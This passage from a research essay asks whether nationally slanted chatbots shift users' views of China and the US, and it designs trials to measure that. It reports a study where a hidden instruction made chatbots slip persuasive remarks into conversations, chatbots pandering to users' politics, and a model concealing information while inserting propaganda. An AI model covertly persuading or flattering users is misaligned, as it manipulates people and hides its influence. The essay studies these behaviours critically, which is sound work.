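Researchers can estimate *n* from logs of real conversations. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets covering 2023 to 2025 and found that only 3.9 percent were political. A conversation counted as political if any of the user's messages dealt with government or public affairs, including wars, court rulings and benefit forms.

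One of the datasets, WildChat, records where users were. In that dataset, political conversations made up 5.8 percent of conversations in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3 percent in North America. Only about 9 to 11 percent of the political conversations were about international relations and diplomacy, depending on the type of country.

Suppose the student has 20 conversations a week. At the African rate, about one of them is political. If a tenth of the political ones concern diplomacy, she has one about diplomacy every two months or so, far less often than the example's one every two weeks, and it may be about Sudan or the European Union. At that rate, the shift would level off at 0.3 points or less.

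This count may be too low. Zu put war in a separate category, and a question about a Chinese-built railway would probably count as policy. Chinese models also sometimes include Beijing's positions in answers about another country's politics, so any political conversation might be relevant. Counting them all would raise *n* to about one a week.

The logs aren't a random sample of users either. People in WildChat used a free public chatbot and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Where few people use AI, those who do may be unusually interested in politics, which could explain part of the high African figure. The classification is also uncertain. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) classified 3.5 percent of 42,300 American conversations from WildChat as political, one and a half times Zu's figure for North America.

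The definition of politics makes an even larger difference. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September and found that 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a narrower category that leaves out geopolitics, and found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May 2026, the same share as home furnishing.

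People ask chatbots about politics more during major events. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Foreign events can have the same effect. On a chatbot that researchers ran for American voters in the summer of 2026, 0.7 percent of conversations were about the war in Iran, more than twice the share about immigration.

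A crisis over Taiwan could therefore prompt the student to ask ten questions in one week. At 0.3 points each, they would shift her attitude by 3 points, just when her opinion might matter most to Beijing and Washington. Half a year later, about 0.2 points would remain. But she would also see far more news about Taiwan than usual that week, and much of it might contradict the chatbot.

People may be easy to influence on the questions they do ask. Anthropic found that voters mostly wanted information from Claude, but were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in little-known contests, such as elections for judges. A user who asks about a foreign government may likewise have no firm opinion yet, so *e* could be higher in these rare conversations than in an experiment that assigns the topic.

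### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in passing

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest test of whether small shifts add up. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the researchers randomly gave some of them a version with a hidden instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. Whenever a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs or taxes, the chatbot was to add a sentence or two against the user's own position on UBI.

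The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

| Exposure | Shift in standard deviations | Approximate shift on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of passing remarks | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 12 points |

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately while some of the passing remarks were weeks old, but the gap is still very large.

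Most people saw few or none of these remarks. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people with the modified version never saw it mentioned. The researchers had chosen UBI because it can come up naturally in many conversations. When it came up too rarely, they added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested topics on its home page, which almost doubled the share of people reached. A developer with a slanted model would also have trouble finding enough natural openings.

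People with the modified chatbot had an average of about two conversations that mentioned UBI. Dividing the one-point shift by two gives an *e* of about half a point, though the study's margin of error allows anything from zero to a little over one, a range that includes the example's 0.3. A slanted answer about China could have a larger effect, because the whole answer would be about China, whereas the remarks about UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation. It could also have a smaller effect, because nobody would have instructed the model to change the user's mind.

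If the shifts had accumulated, the difference between the groups should have grown over the eight weeks. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their attitudes shifted no more. This is some evidence against accumulation. But the margin of error in each weekly survey was about as large as the effect at the end, so slow growth would have been hard to detect. With only two exposures in eight weeks, there was also little to accumulate.

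Another comparison suggests that the shifts faded quickly. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had one within a week, and 0.034 in the whole sample. What people chose to talk about determined which group they fell into, so Velez and colleagues don't treat the differences as causal.

A side experiment gives a better estimate of *r*. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favorable view to some and a balanced view to the rest. The favorable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Participants therefore kept 60 percent of the shift, equivalent to about 84 percent each week. The follow-ups of single conversations described earlier imply about 80 percent a week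 over the first month and between 91 and 96 percent over five to ten months. The example's 90 percent is plausible, but no single rate fits both periods because the shift fades faster at first.

Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment but canceled it because the effect was so small. It is therefore unknown whether any of the shift lasted. All the participants were Americans judging an economic policy, and a year of use could have a different effect than eight weeks did.

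An earlier four-week experiment shows why researchers can't simply compare heavy and light users instead. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice, and to talk about personal matters, other matters or anything they liked. They measured aspects of wellbeing, such as loneliness and emotional dependence on AI, rather than political attitudes. The assigned conditions made no detectable difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse in every condition.

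The study randomized the type of conversation but not the amount, so this result has the same weakness as the surveys of TikTok users. Lonely people may have chosen to use the chatbot more.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the hundredth answer about China the same effect as the first, but the student may hear the same points about Chinese-built ports repeatedly. If each conversation had half the effect of the one before, the total could never exceed 0.6 points, even if nothing faded. Repetition could also make a claim seem more familiar and so more believable, in which case later answers would have more effect than if it halved each time. The UBI experiment had too few exposures per person to show which happens.

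A constant *r* also assumes that every week is alike, but contrary news comes in bursts. A dispute over Kenya's debts to Chinese banks could undo in a few days what the chatbot had built up in six months, and a friendly summit could improve attitudes toward China just as quickly.

Some users will stop using a chatbot they find biased. In the UBI experiment, people with the modified chatbot were slightly more likely to say it felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it (about 0.11 standard deviations on each question). But they didn't trust it measurably less, and they sent about as many messages as the control group. This suggests that mild slant drives few people away within two months, especially when researchers are paying them to stay. Over a longer time, the most skeptical users may leave, and a study that surveys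 only the remaining users would overstate the average effect.

Chatbots also adapt to the people who use them. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested this by having AI-simulated users with different politics talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the simulated user's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, and their confidence about the same facts varied with who seemed to be asking.

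If the same happens with China, *e* will be positive for admirers and close to zero or negative for critics, and months of use could widen the gap between the two groups. Such answers could also protect critics from a model's national slant, but they would do so by confirming whatever critics already believe. The experiment used simulated users, so it measured the answers and not their effect on anyone's opinion.

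The formula covers only content effects. A product-image effect could grow with every use, even for statistics homework. If each of the student's 20 weekly conversations raised her opinion of China by 0.01 points, the shift would level off at 2 points, more than in the main example. No experiment supports the 0.01 figure, and the effect might just as well come entirely from her being impressed in the first week.

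### Why some effects of media last

Larger and longer experiments on other media suggest that an effect lasts mainly when people keep seeing the material that caused it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to one of two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. The chronological feed showed the latest posts from accounts the user followed, while the algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and changed the order.

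Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations but didn't change party loyalty. Opinions on the war in Ukraine moved toward Russia's position by the same amount, and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose by 7.4 percentage points.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more conservative activists, and some users began to follow them, so they would keep seeing those activists after returning to the chronological feed. But the people in the two tests had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

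X's effect was more than three times as large as that of the UBI remarks, after a similar number of weeks. The experiments differ in many ways, and one obvious difference is the amount of politics. Nearly half the posts in participants' feeds were political, compared with about one in 25 chatbot conversations.

A chatbot can send users to other sources. In *AI Pandering*, the two chatbots recommended different news outlets to people with different politics. If the student starts reading a Chinese state newspaper because DeepSeek linked to it, she may keep reading it long after she has forgotten the answer. The formula doesn't include this lasting increase in her exposure.

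Paying people to change their viewing habits had a less lasting effect. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week. After a month, the viewers, even strong partisans, differed from a control group in what they believed about current events and in some political attitudes. But when the payments stopped, most went back to their old viewing habits, and the effects had largely faded two months later.

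An experiment in China had the opposite result, because a temporary payment created a lasting habit. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software to bypass the country's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. With access alone, nearly half the students never used the software, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. So a lack of access wasn't the only reason they hadn't been reading foreign news.

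Some students also got small rewards for answering quizzes about articles on those sites, and they kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended. Their knowledge and opinions, including their trust in the Chinese government, changed substantially and stayed changed. The students seem to have underestimated how useful the foreign news would be until they tried it.

A chatbot also makes information available without making people want it. The student in Nairobi could ask DeepSeek for Beijing's view of any subject, and a student in Beijing who gets around the block on ChatGPT could ask it about Tiananmen, but neither will learn much of this if they mainly ask for help with coursework. People in countries with heavily restricted internet access who reach a foreign chatbot have usually gone to some trouble, so they already wanted such information. That would explain why political conversations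 in Zu's logs were slightly more common in those countries (3.9 percent) than in countries with open access (2.9 percent).

The quiz result suggests how demand could grow. A developer could get users into the habit of asking a chatbot about world affairs by adding a daily news digest or a suggested question on the home page. This would make *n* much larger without making any answer more slanted.

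### Text that other people read

People can also encounter a model's slant without using a chatbot, by reading an essay, translation or summary that someone else made with one. In Zu's data, about a quarter of political messages asked for help writing a text or processing an existing one, as did about a third in WildChat. People can read these texts without being curious about politics, so the low number of political questions is a poor guide to how many people read the answers.

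Suppose a reporter in Nairobi has DeepSeek summarize a document about a Chinese-funded railway, and 20,000 people read the resulting article. If its wording shifts each reader's attitude by 0.01 points, nobody's opinion changes noticeably, but the shifts total 200 points, about as much as 667 direct conversations at 0.3 points each. These numbers are also invented, and an editor may remove the slant before publication. The example shows only that a few professional users could have a larger total effect than many students.

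Readers of such an article also see no label showing where the chatbot was built. They see the name of a Kenyan newspaper, and any trust they have in the paper extends to the chatbot's wording. Even the reporter may not notice a change in a translation, because people often use a translator when they can't read the original.

Code comments are a less likely route, since few mention politics. But people do read other text in software, such as country menus. The international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, and programmers who copied the list have spread that wording for years without AI. A model that inserts official terms into routine tasks could spread more of them, but seeing a phrase in a menu probably does little to change anyone's opinion of China.

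Secondhand influence may also be weak even when the text is about politics. In the Beijing experiment, students passed some of what they had learned to their roommates, but the effect was small. No experiment seems to have measured how reading AI-written text affects people's opinion of the country that built the model.

Text published online can also end up in the training data of later models, as Chinese state wording already has. An essay or translation written with DeepSeek could enter an American model's training data the same way and reach people who have never used a Chinese model.

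## How the effect could be measured

The direct test would be a randomized experiment in a third country, such as Kenya, where both American and Chinese chatbots are foreign. Researchers would recruit adults who use chatbots or would like to, survey them, and randomly assign each person to one of four groups for six months. Three groups would get free access to an American, a Chinese or a local chatbot, and the fourth would keep its usual habits. The local chatbot would probably be a foreign open-weight model that a Kenyan university had post-trained and renamed.

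Free access alone might not change what people use. RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* notes that free versions are so common that most users never notice the price difference between American and Chinese models. Researchers would have to offer something better, such as higher usage limits or free mobile data. They could also make switching easier. In the eight-week UBI trial, Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a "handoff document", in which their usual chatbot summarized their instructions and preferences for the new one.

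The surveys would ask for thermometer ratings of China, the United States and several other countries. They would also test factual knowledge, such as Washington's position on Taiwan, and ask policy questions, such as whether Kenya should borrow more from Chinese banks. Participants would answer twice before the trial, a few times during it, at the end, and again six months later. Researchers should announce the main outcome in advance. If they test eight independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed.

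### Separating the causes

If the DeepSeek group ends up warmer toward China than the ChatGPT group, the cause could be the answers, the brand or the quality of the product. To tell these apart, researchers could build eight versions of their own app, varying three things independently: which country's model runs it, which country the label names, and whether its answers about China are slanted toward Beijing or balanced. A matching set would do the same for the United States, with answers either slanted toward Washington or balanced.

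| Comparison | Kept the same | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted or balanced answers | Model and label | Content effect of the slant |
| Chinese or American label | Model and answers | Label effect |
| Chinese or American label, among people with balanced answers | Model and answers | Product-image effect, approximately |
| Chinese or American model | Label and instructions about slant | Other differences, such as quality and style |

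The label effect has two parts. Users may credit the named country for a good product, and the label may also affect whether they trust what the chatbot tells them about China. When the answers are balanced, there is no slant to accept or reject, so any remaining difference between labels should come mostly from credit for the product. But seeing the word "Chinese" every day could change users' feelings about China even if the chatbot were mediocre. Researchers could test this by adding versions that run a weaker model. If the Chinese label improves China's image more on the better chatbot, users are giving China credit for quality.

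These invented thermometer ratings of China, from people who all use the same model, show how the comparisons work.

| | Balanced answers | Slanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| American label | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Chinese label | 60.8 | 61.4 |

In this example, the content effect is 1 point under the American label and 0.6 points under the Chinese one, so knowing the origin makes the slant slightly less persuasive. The product-image effect, which is the difference between the two ratings in the balanced column, is 0.8 points. Overall, the Chinese label still improves China's rating.

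Researchers would measure the effect of accurate answers by comparing people who get balanced answers from an unlabeled app with the group that keeps its usual habits.

It is difficult to produce an equal slant in both directions. With the first draft of Velez and colleagues' hidden instruction, the chatbot brought up UBI in 8 of 40 test conversations when it was told to argue for it, but in only 2 of 40 when it was told to argue against it. They revised the instruction with an automated method that narrowed the gap, but in the trial people in the "for" group still had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned UBI, compared with 1.8 in the "against" group. If a chatbot told to favor Beijing likewise expressed its slant more often than one told to favor Washington, the pro-Beijing slant would look more effective only because users saw more of it.

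Labelling an American model as Chinese raises an ethical problem because it means lying to participants. Researchers could avoid this by using some products that fit two true labels. For example, they could tell one group that Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1 comes from an American company, and tell another that the underlying model is Chinese.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose six months of use shifts ratings of China by 1 point, and ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (called power) and accept a 5 percent chance of finding an effect when none exists.

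Even with no effect, two groups will differ somewhat by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance difference. For two groups of *n* people each, it is

$$25\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

A difference counts as significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured difference to pass that mark four times out of five, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. The 1-point effect must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

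$$1 = 2.8 \times 25\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 2 \times (2.8 \times 25)^2 = 9{,}800.$$

Surveying people before the trial reduces the number of people needed, because much of the variation between them existed before anyone got a chatbot. If the earlier ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the final ones, they account for 0.8², or 64 percent, of the variance. Adjusting for them leaves 36 percent, so the trial needs 0.36 × 9,800, or about 3,500, people per group.

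Some people given DeepSeek will hardly open it, and some would have used it anyway. If assignment changes use for only half of the group, a 1-point effect on those people becomes an average difference of half a point. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting half the effect takes four times as many people, or about 14,000 per group.

| Situation | People per group |
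|---|---|
| One survey, at the end | 9,800 |
| Earlier survey with a correlation of 0.8 | 3,500 |
| The same, but assignment changes use for only half | 14,000 |
| The same, and 19 percent don't take the final survey | 17,400 |

The UBI trial suggests that these assumptions are reasonable. Assignment to the modified chatbot led to a 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued the intended side, and the final survey reached 81 percent of participants. The researchers had measured opinions of UBI six times before the trial. Their margin of error implies that adjusting for those answers and other factors improved precision as much as a correlation of roughly 0.85 to 0.9 between earlier and final answers would. Feelings about a foreign country may be less stable over six months. If the correlation were 0.6, a trial measuring them would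 need about 25,000 people per group even without dropout.

The same participants can be used to test several effects, so the study doesn't need eight times as many people. Half of all participants get slanted answers and half get balanced ones, so 28,000 people in total would be enough to measure the effect of slant, and the same 28,000 could be used to measure the effect of the label. The product-image comparison uses only the people who get balanced answers, so it needs 56,000 in total. Confirming that the label weakens the effect of slant, as in the invented example, would take far more people. Detecting that 0.4-point difference would require about 44,000 in each of the four cells.

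A study with 500 people per group could rule out a large effect. With the same baseline survey, and if assignment again changed chatbot use for only half the participants, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 5 points among the people whose use changed. If the true shift is 1 point, the study will usually find nothing significant. If it does find a significant shift in the right direction, chance must have inflated the estimate to at least 3.7 points, because a smaller estimate would not be significant. A set of small studies could therefore produce several reports of no effect and an occasional report of a much larger one, even though the true shift was 1 point in all of them.

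Short studies have a similar problem. In the earlier example of accumulating shifts, the student's rating of China rises by 1.4 points in 26 weeks but only by about 0.5 in the first four. A four-week study would need about seven times as many people as a 26-week study to detect the shift, and it still couldn't show whether the effect keeps growing after the fourth week.

Recruiting this many people by email looks unrealistic. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters, of whom 4,423 enrolled and 3,160 entered the randomized part of the trial. At that rate, filling four groups of 17,400 would require about 109 million invitations, roughly twice the population of Kenya. A partnership with a phone company would be more practical. The UBI trial paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Paying the three chatbot groups at that rate for 26 weeks would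 cost about $5.4 million.

### Suspicion, dropout and consent

Participants who are asked about China every week will probably guess what the study is about. Some will give the answers they think the researchers want, and others may start asking the chatbot about China because the survey reminded them of it. Asking about ten countries and several unrelated subjects would make the purpose less obvious. Researchers could also excuse a random group from the weekly surveys. If that group's final ratings differ from everyone else's, the surveys have affected opinions. The last questionnaire could end by asking participants what they thought the study was testing.

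Dropout matters most when different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose the slanted group would rate China at 60 on average if everyone stayed, but 5 percent leave in annoyance. If those people would have rated China at 40, the average among the rest is about 61, although nobody's opinion has changed. This one-point difference is as large as the effect the trial is meant to detect. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the app, and pay them the same as everyone else for the final survey. In the UBI trial, response rates were almost identical in every group, at 81.2 or 81.3 percent.

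Informed consent is another difficulty, because fully explaining the slant would warn participants about it. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information. Incerti and colleagues told theirs before they agreed to take part that they might see content from the Chinese government. General statements like these may not affect the results much, since the general notice had no detectable effect in the experiment that warned people about ChatGPT's political bias.

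After their experiment, Incerti and colleagues explained its purpose and offered viewpoints that differed from those in the videos. In a longer trial, such a debriefing could undo the effect, so a survey six months later would not show how much of it lasts on its own. Debriefing participants after that survey would avoid this problem but leave them with a slanted picture for a year. One compromise is to create the slant only by selecting true facts, and to debrief a random half of the participants early. Researchers should also guarantee funding for the last survey, even if the first results are small, because the trial would be looking for slow changes.

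The logs would contain private conversations, possibly including criticism of the participants' own government. Researchers could have software label each conversation by subject and then delete the text. They would also have to decide who else could receive the conversations. South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched there, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). Running DeepSeek's open-weight model on the researchers' own servers would avoid such transfers, but participants wouldn't encounter the filters in the official app. A smaller group could use that app so researchers could estimate how much the filters change the results.

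### Tracking the models

If the trial finds no effect, DeepSeek's answers may have been slanted without changing anyone's mind, or an update in the second month may have removed the slant. Researchers can tell which happened only if they recorded the answers during the trial.

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Metaxa and Engler propose asking many models the same questions every day or week and keeping the answers. Their reasons form the acronym DEEP. Models are *dynamic*, because they change even between announced updates, and *ephemeral*, because many answers disappear once the user closes the page. They are also *embedded* in apps whose filters and other software alter the output, and *personalized*, because many chatbots remember what a user has told them.

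Their own system, AI Watchman, queries language models on hundreds of topics each week. Early results suggest that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating abortion medication, and returned to its usual rate a week later. An audit run only in that week would have overstated how often GPT-5 usually refuses such questions.

Metaxa and Engler found that a question has to be repeated 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. If the trial asked three chatbots 200 questions about China and the United States each week, in two languages and 20 times per language, it would collect 24,000 answers a week, or 624,000 in six months. Metaxa and Engler also want laws that protect such research, because AI companies might take legal action to discourage it.

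A fixed list of questions won't match what participants ask. Velez and colleagues took real conversations that participants had before the trial and replayed them with the chatbot instructed to persuade, to predict how often it would have a chance to do so. Researchers could similarly send a Kenyan student's question about railway debt to all three chatbots and compare the replies. That would show how much her assigned chatbot differed from the other two on subjects she cared about.

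Researchers must also decide whether to let the models change. They can keep an open-weight model unchanged so that the result applies to one known system, though that model may be obsolete by the time they publish. Official apps are more realistic, but their updates would alter the treatment partway through the study. Researchers could keep the main versions fixed and monitor the official apps alongside them to see whether the result is still relevant. If a change is unavoidable, it should reach every group at the same time, as it did when Velez and colleagues added features to their app mid-study.

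### Bans, outages and launches

When a government or company changes access to a chatbot, researchers can sometimes treat the change as a natural experiment. One possible case is South Korea, where DeepSeek's app disappeared from app stores on February 15, 2025, and returned on April 28. Researchers could compare how opinion of China changed in South Korea and in Japan over those ten weeks. The comparison assumes that opinion in the two countries would have moved in parallel if the app had stayed available in South Korea.

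That assumption is doubtful. The pause came with news that a Chinese company was mishandling personal data, and an official advised people to delete the app or stop entering personal information, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Either the news or the advice could lower people's opinion of China, whether or not they used DeepSeek. South Korea was also going through a political crisis that Japan didn't share.

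The pause also affected too few people. Those who already had the app, about 1.2 million smartphone users in late January, could keep using it. Suppose the pause kept another million people, about 2 percent of the population, from starting, and that using DeepSeek would have raised their rating of China by 1 point. The national average would then be 0.02 points lower than it would have been without the pause. By the first calculation above, detecting that difference would take surveys of about 24 million people each. A better design would compare people who tried to install the app just before the pause with people who tried just after it, if researchers could find them.

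Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 affected existing users too. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered as many users found ways around the block. Two days without ChatGPT is unlikely to change someone's opinion of the United States.

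An American case has a different flaw. In June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, so the company switched both models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. Less powerful Claude models remained available, and access to the newest ones returned about two weeks later, according to another article in Fortune (2026). If users in Brazil had thought worse of the United States that month, the most likely reason would be the order rather than the loss of access.

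Other bans hardly change what people use at home. The October 2026 order to remove DeepSeek from American federal civilian systems did not apply to private computers or personal use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). A technical outage would be a cleaner test than a ban because it has no political message, but outages usually last only hours.

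Launches can have a longer effect on which chatbots people use. According to RAND, Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, and passed 20 percent in 11 countries. Researchers could compare opinion of China in countries where use of these models grew quickly with opinion in countries where it grew slowly. But growth was strongest in developing countries and in those with close ties to China, where opinion may have been changing for other reasons.

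A staggered launch would be more useful if the order in which regions got the chatbot were unrelated to trends in opinion. For instance, a phone maker could introduce a preinstalled chatbot in some Kenyan counties six months before others. If it chose the first counties by lottery, the launch would be an inexpensive randomized trial.

### Panel surveys and usage logs

Researchers can also survey the same people repeatedly and, with permission, link their answers to their chatbot logs. This shows whether a person's view of China changes after she starts using DeepSeek. Comparing her with her earlier self removes the influence of anything stable, such as her upbringing or general trust in governments. The logs would also record her questions and the chatbot's answers, which she may not remember.

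A panel's results can still be confounded by anything that changes at the same time as a person's chatbot use. A student who wins a scholarship to Wuhan may install DeepSeek to practice Chinese and grow fonder of China in the same month. The panel would record the new app followed by the warmer opinion, although the scholarship caused both. A panel would still be worth running, because it could measure how often people in Kenya or Brazil ask chatbots about the two countries, which would help show whether the large trial is worth its cost.

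Comparing heavy and light users at one point in time is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't include their earlier opinions. In a randomized trial, however, researchers can validly test whether assignment had a larger effect on people who were already heavy users before the trial began. In the UBI trial, the effect was larger among those who had used the platform most beforehand, but most differences between subgroups were too small to distinguish from chance.

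### Simulated respondents

Having language models play the participants would be much cheaper. In *Debiasing International Attitudes*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce Americans' views of China from 2005 to 2025 this way. They created 50 simulated Americans with profiles based on real surveys and social media accounts. For each year, each one saw 50 headlines about China, chose five articles to read and then answered Pew's favorability question.

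The simulated Americans became far more negative about China than real ones. With GPT-4o, the average rating was off by 28.9 percent. The error fell to 14.3 percent when a second model criticized each article before the simulated person reacted to it. With the Chinese model Qwen3-14b, the best result was off by 24.9 percent. Both models were much worse at reproducing the years when opinion improved than the years when it worsened, so a simulation like this could easily miss the recent improvement in China's image.

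The two models also responded differently when the researchers swapped China and the United States in the news stories. Sukiennik and colleagues suggest that each model may respond more favorably to news about its own country. If so, a simulated trial of national slant would partly measure the slant of the model playing the participants.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three subjects, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. They then had six models answer as each participant, using that person's demographic details and personality scores, and compared the simulated answers with the person's own. None of the models could reproduce participants' initial opinions. When given those opinions, five of the six showed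 no significant bias toward one side, but they changed their answers more often than people did, and by smaller amounts.

Such errors are too large for this question. A 1-point shift on the thermometer equals 0.04 points on Pohl and colleagues' five-point scale. Even with the correct starting opinions, four of the six models gave average answers that were off by more than that, and the typical error for an individual was between 0.64 and 0.90 points. An error that was the same in every group would cancel out, but a model that makes many small changes where people make none could create an effect that doesn't exist. Pohl and colleagues also warn of "simulation drift", in which the simulated opinions become a less realistic starting point after each round, so six simulated months would probably be less reliable than one simulated conversation.

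Simulated users can still help with preparation. Velez and colleagues used simulated users to check whether their models followed the hidden instruction, and found that DeepSeek V3.2 argued its assigned side in 45 of 60 exchanges. Researchers could test a slanted chatbot the same way before any real student in Nairobi used it.

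## Whether developers should prevent the effect, and how

A trial that could detect a one-point shift would take a long time to organize and run, while developers release new models every few months. Developers therefore have to decide how a chatbot should talk about China or the United States before anyone knows whether its answers change users' opinions. They also have to decide what to prevent, which could be false statements, omissions that the user can't see, one-sided framing, or any change in opinion at all.

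### What a developer could try to prevent

False statements are the easiest case. A developer should correct a false claim, such as DeepSeek's about Washington's position on Taiwan, even if the claim changes nobody's view of China. When NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media, the models repeated or failed to correct them 60 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. But some sentences mix facts with a position. "Taiwan is part of China" could be about who governs the island, which government other countries recognize, or who ought to govern it. A model can answer the first two questions accurately and attribute each view on the third to the people who hold it.

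Omissions are harder, because every answer leaves out nearly everything known about a subject. An omission becomes concealment when the model leaves out something the user needs, for a reason unrelated to helping her, and the answer doesn't disclose this. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers" about Estonia's security. A user who gets a fluent answer has no reason to look elsewhere, as she would after a refusal, which shows her that something is missing. Developers should therefore treat concealment in a fluent answer as a worse failure than a refusal, although an audit that counts only refusals would score it as an improvement.

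An answer can also be accurate and reasonably complete but still favor one side. In China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researchers asked Alibaba's Qwen about China's international reputation and made its reasoning begin with a sentence about remembering what its fine-tuning required it to say about China. Qwen then listed guidelines, including one to make the answer positive, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). The list may not be genuine, because the researchers' sentence implied that there were rules, and a language model will continue such a sentence whether or not it is true. Qwen's ordinary answers are better evidence of how it frames China.

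No developer can eliminate framing, because every description involves a choice of words. But developers can train a model to apply the same standard to different countries. If its description of a railway built with Chinese loans mentions debt, its description of one built with American loans should too. The two descriptions may still differ in how favorable they are, since one loan may have worse terms. Chupilkin's method of keeping a policy the same and changing only its supporters is a good way to find double standards.

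Developers should not try to prevent every change in opinion. The student in Nairobi may like China more after reading an accurate account of how it reduced poverty, and less after reading one about mass detention in Xinjiang. A chatbot could keep her opinion fixed only by withholding both. DeliberationBench compares a chatbot's influence with that of informed discussion, a standard under which some influence is good. To hold opinions steady, a developer would also have to track how each user felt about China and adjust the chatbot's answers whenever that changed. This would be more manipulative than most of the slant that audits have found.

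The same reasoning applies to the product-image effect. If the student thinks better of Chinese engineers because DeepSeek taught her statistics, nobody has misled her. A developer would mislead her if it hid or lied about where the model came from.

### Consent, hidden sources and scale

One argument for preventing slant is that users haven't agreed to it. A student who asks for help with an essay hasn't asked the chatbot to improve her opinion of China. Readers of a partisan newspaper can usually tell which side it is on, and many choose it for that reason, but hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for its position on Taiwan. A disclosure in the terms of service would do little to help, because few people read them and a developer can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed.

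A second argument is that this kind of influence "severs information and opinion from their source," as Waight and colleagues, quoted by Osmonbekov, warn. Someone who reads a claim in a Chinese state newspaper can see who published it, but a ChatGPT user who reads the same claim sees only ChatGPT's wording. An American company may have picked up the slant by accident, but it chose the training data and can test the model before release, which users can't do, so it has the best chance of finding and correcting the slant.

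The third argument is that a few systems reach very many people. Suppose 1,000 history teachers each tilt their account of China by 5 points on some scale, at random in one direction or the other. Most of the tilts cancel out, and the average tilt will typically be about

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.16 \text{ points}.$$

If 1,000 teachers use the same chatbot to prepare their lessons and copy its 5-point tilt, their average tilt is 5 points. Without the chatbot, their individual biases would only partly cancel out, because teachers in one country share textbooks and newspapers. But chatbots could also align the biases of teachers in different countries, and a single update could change them all at once.

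### Objections and replies

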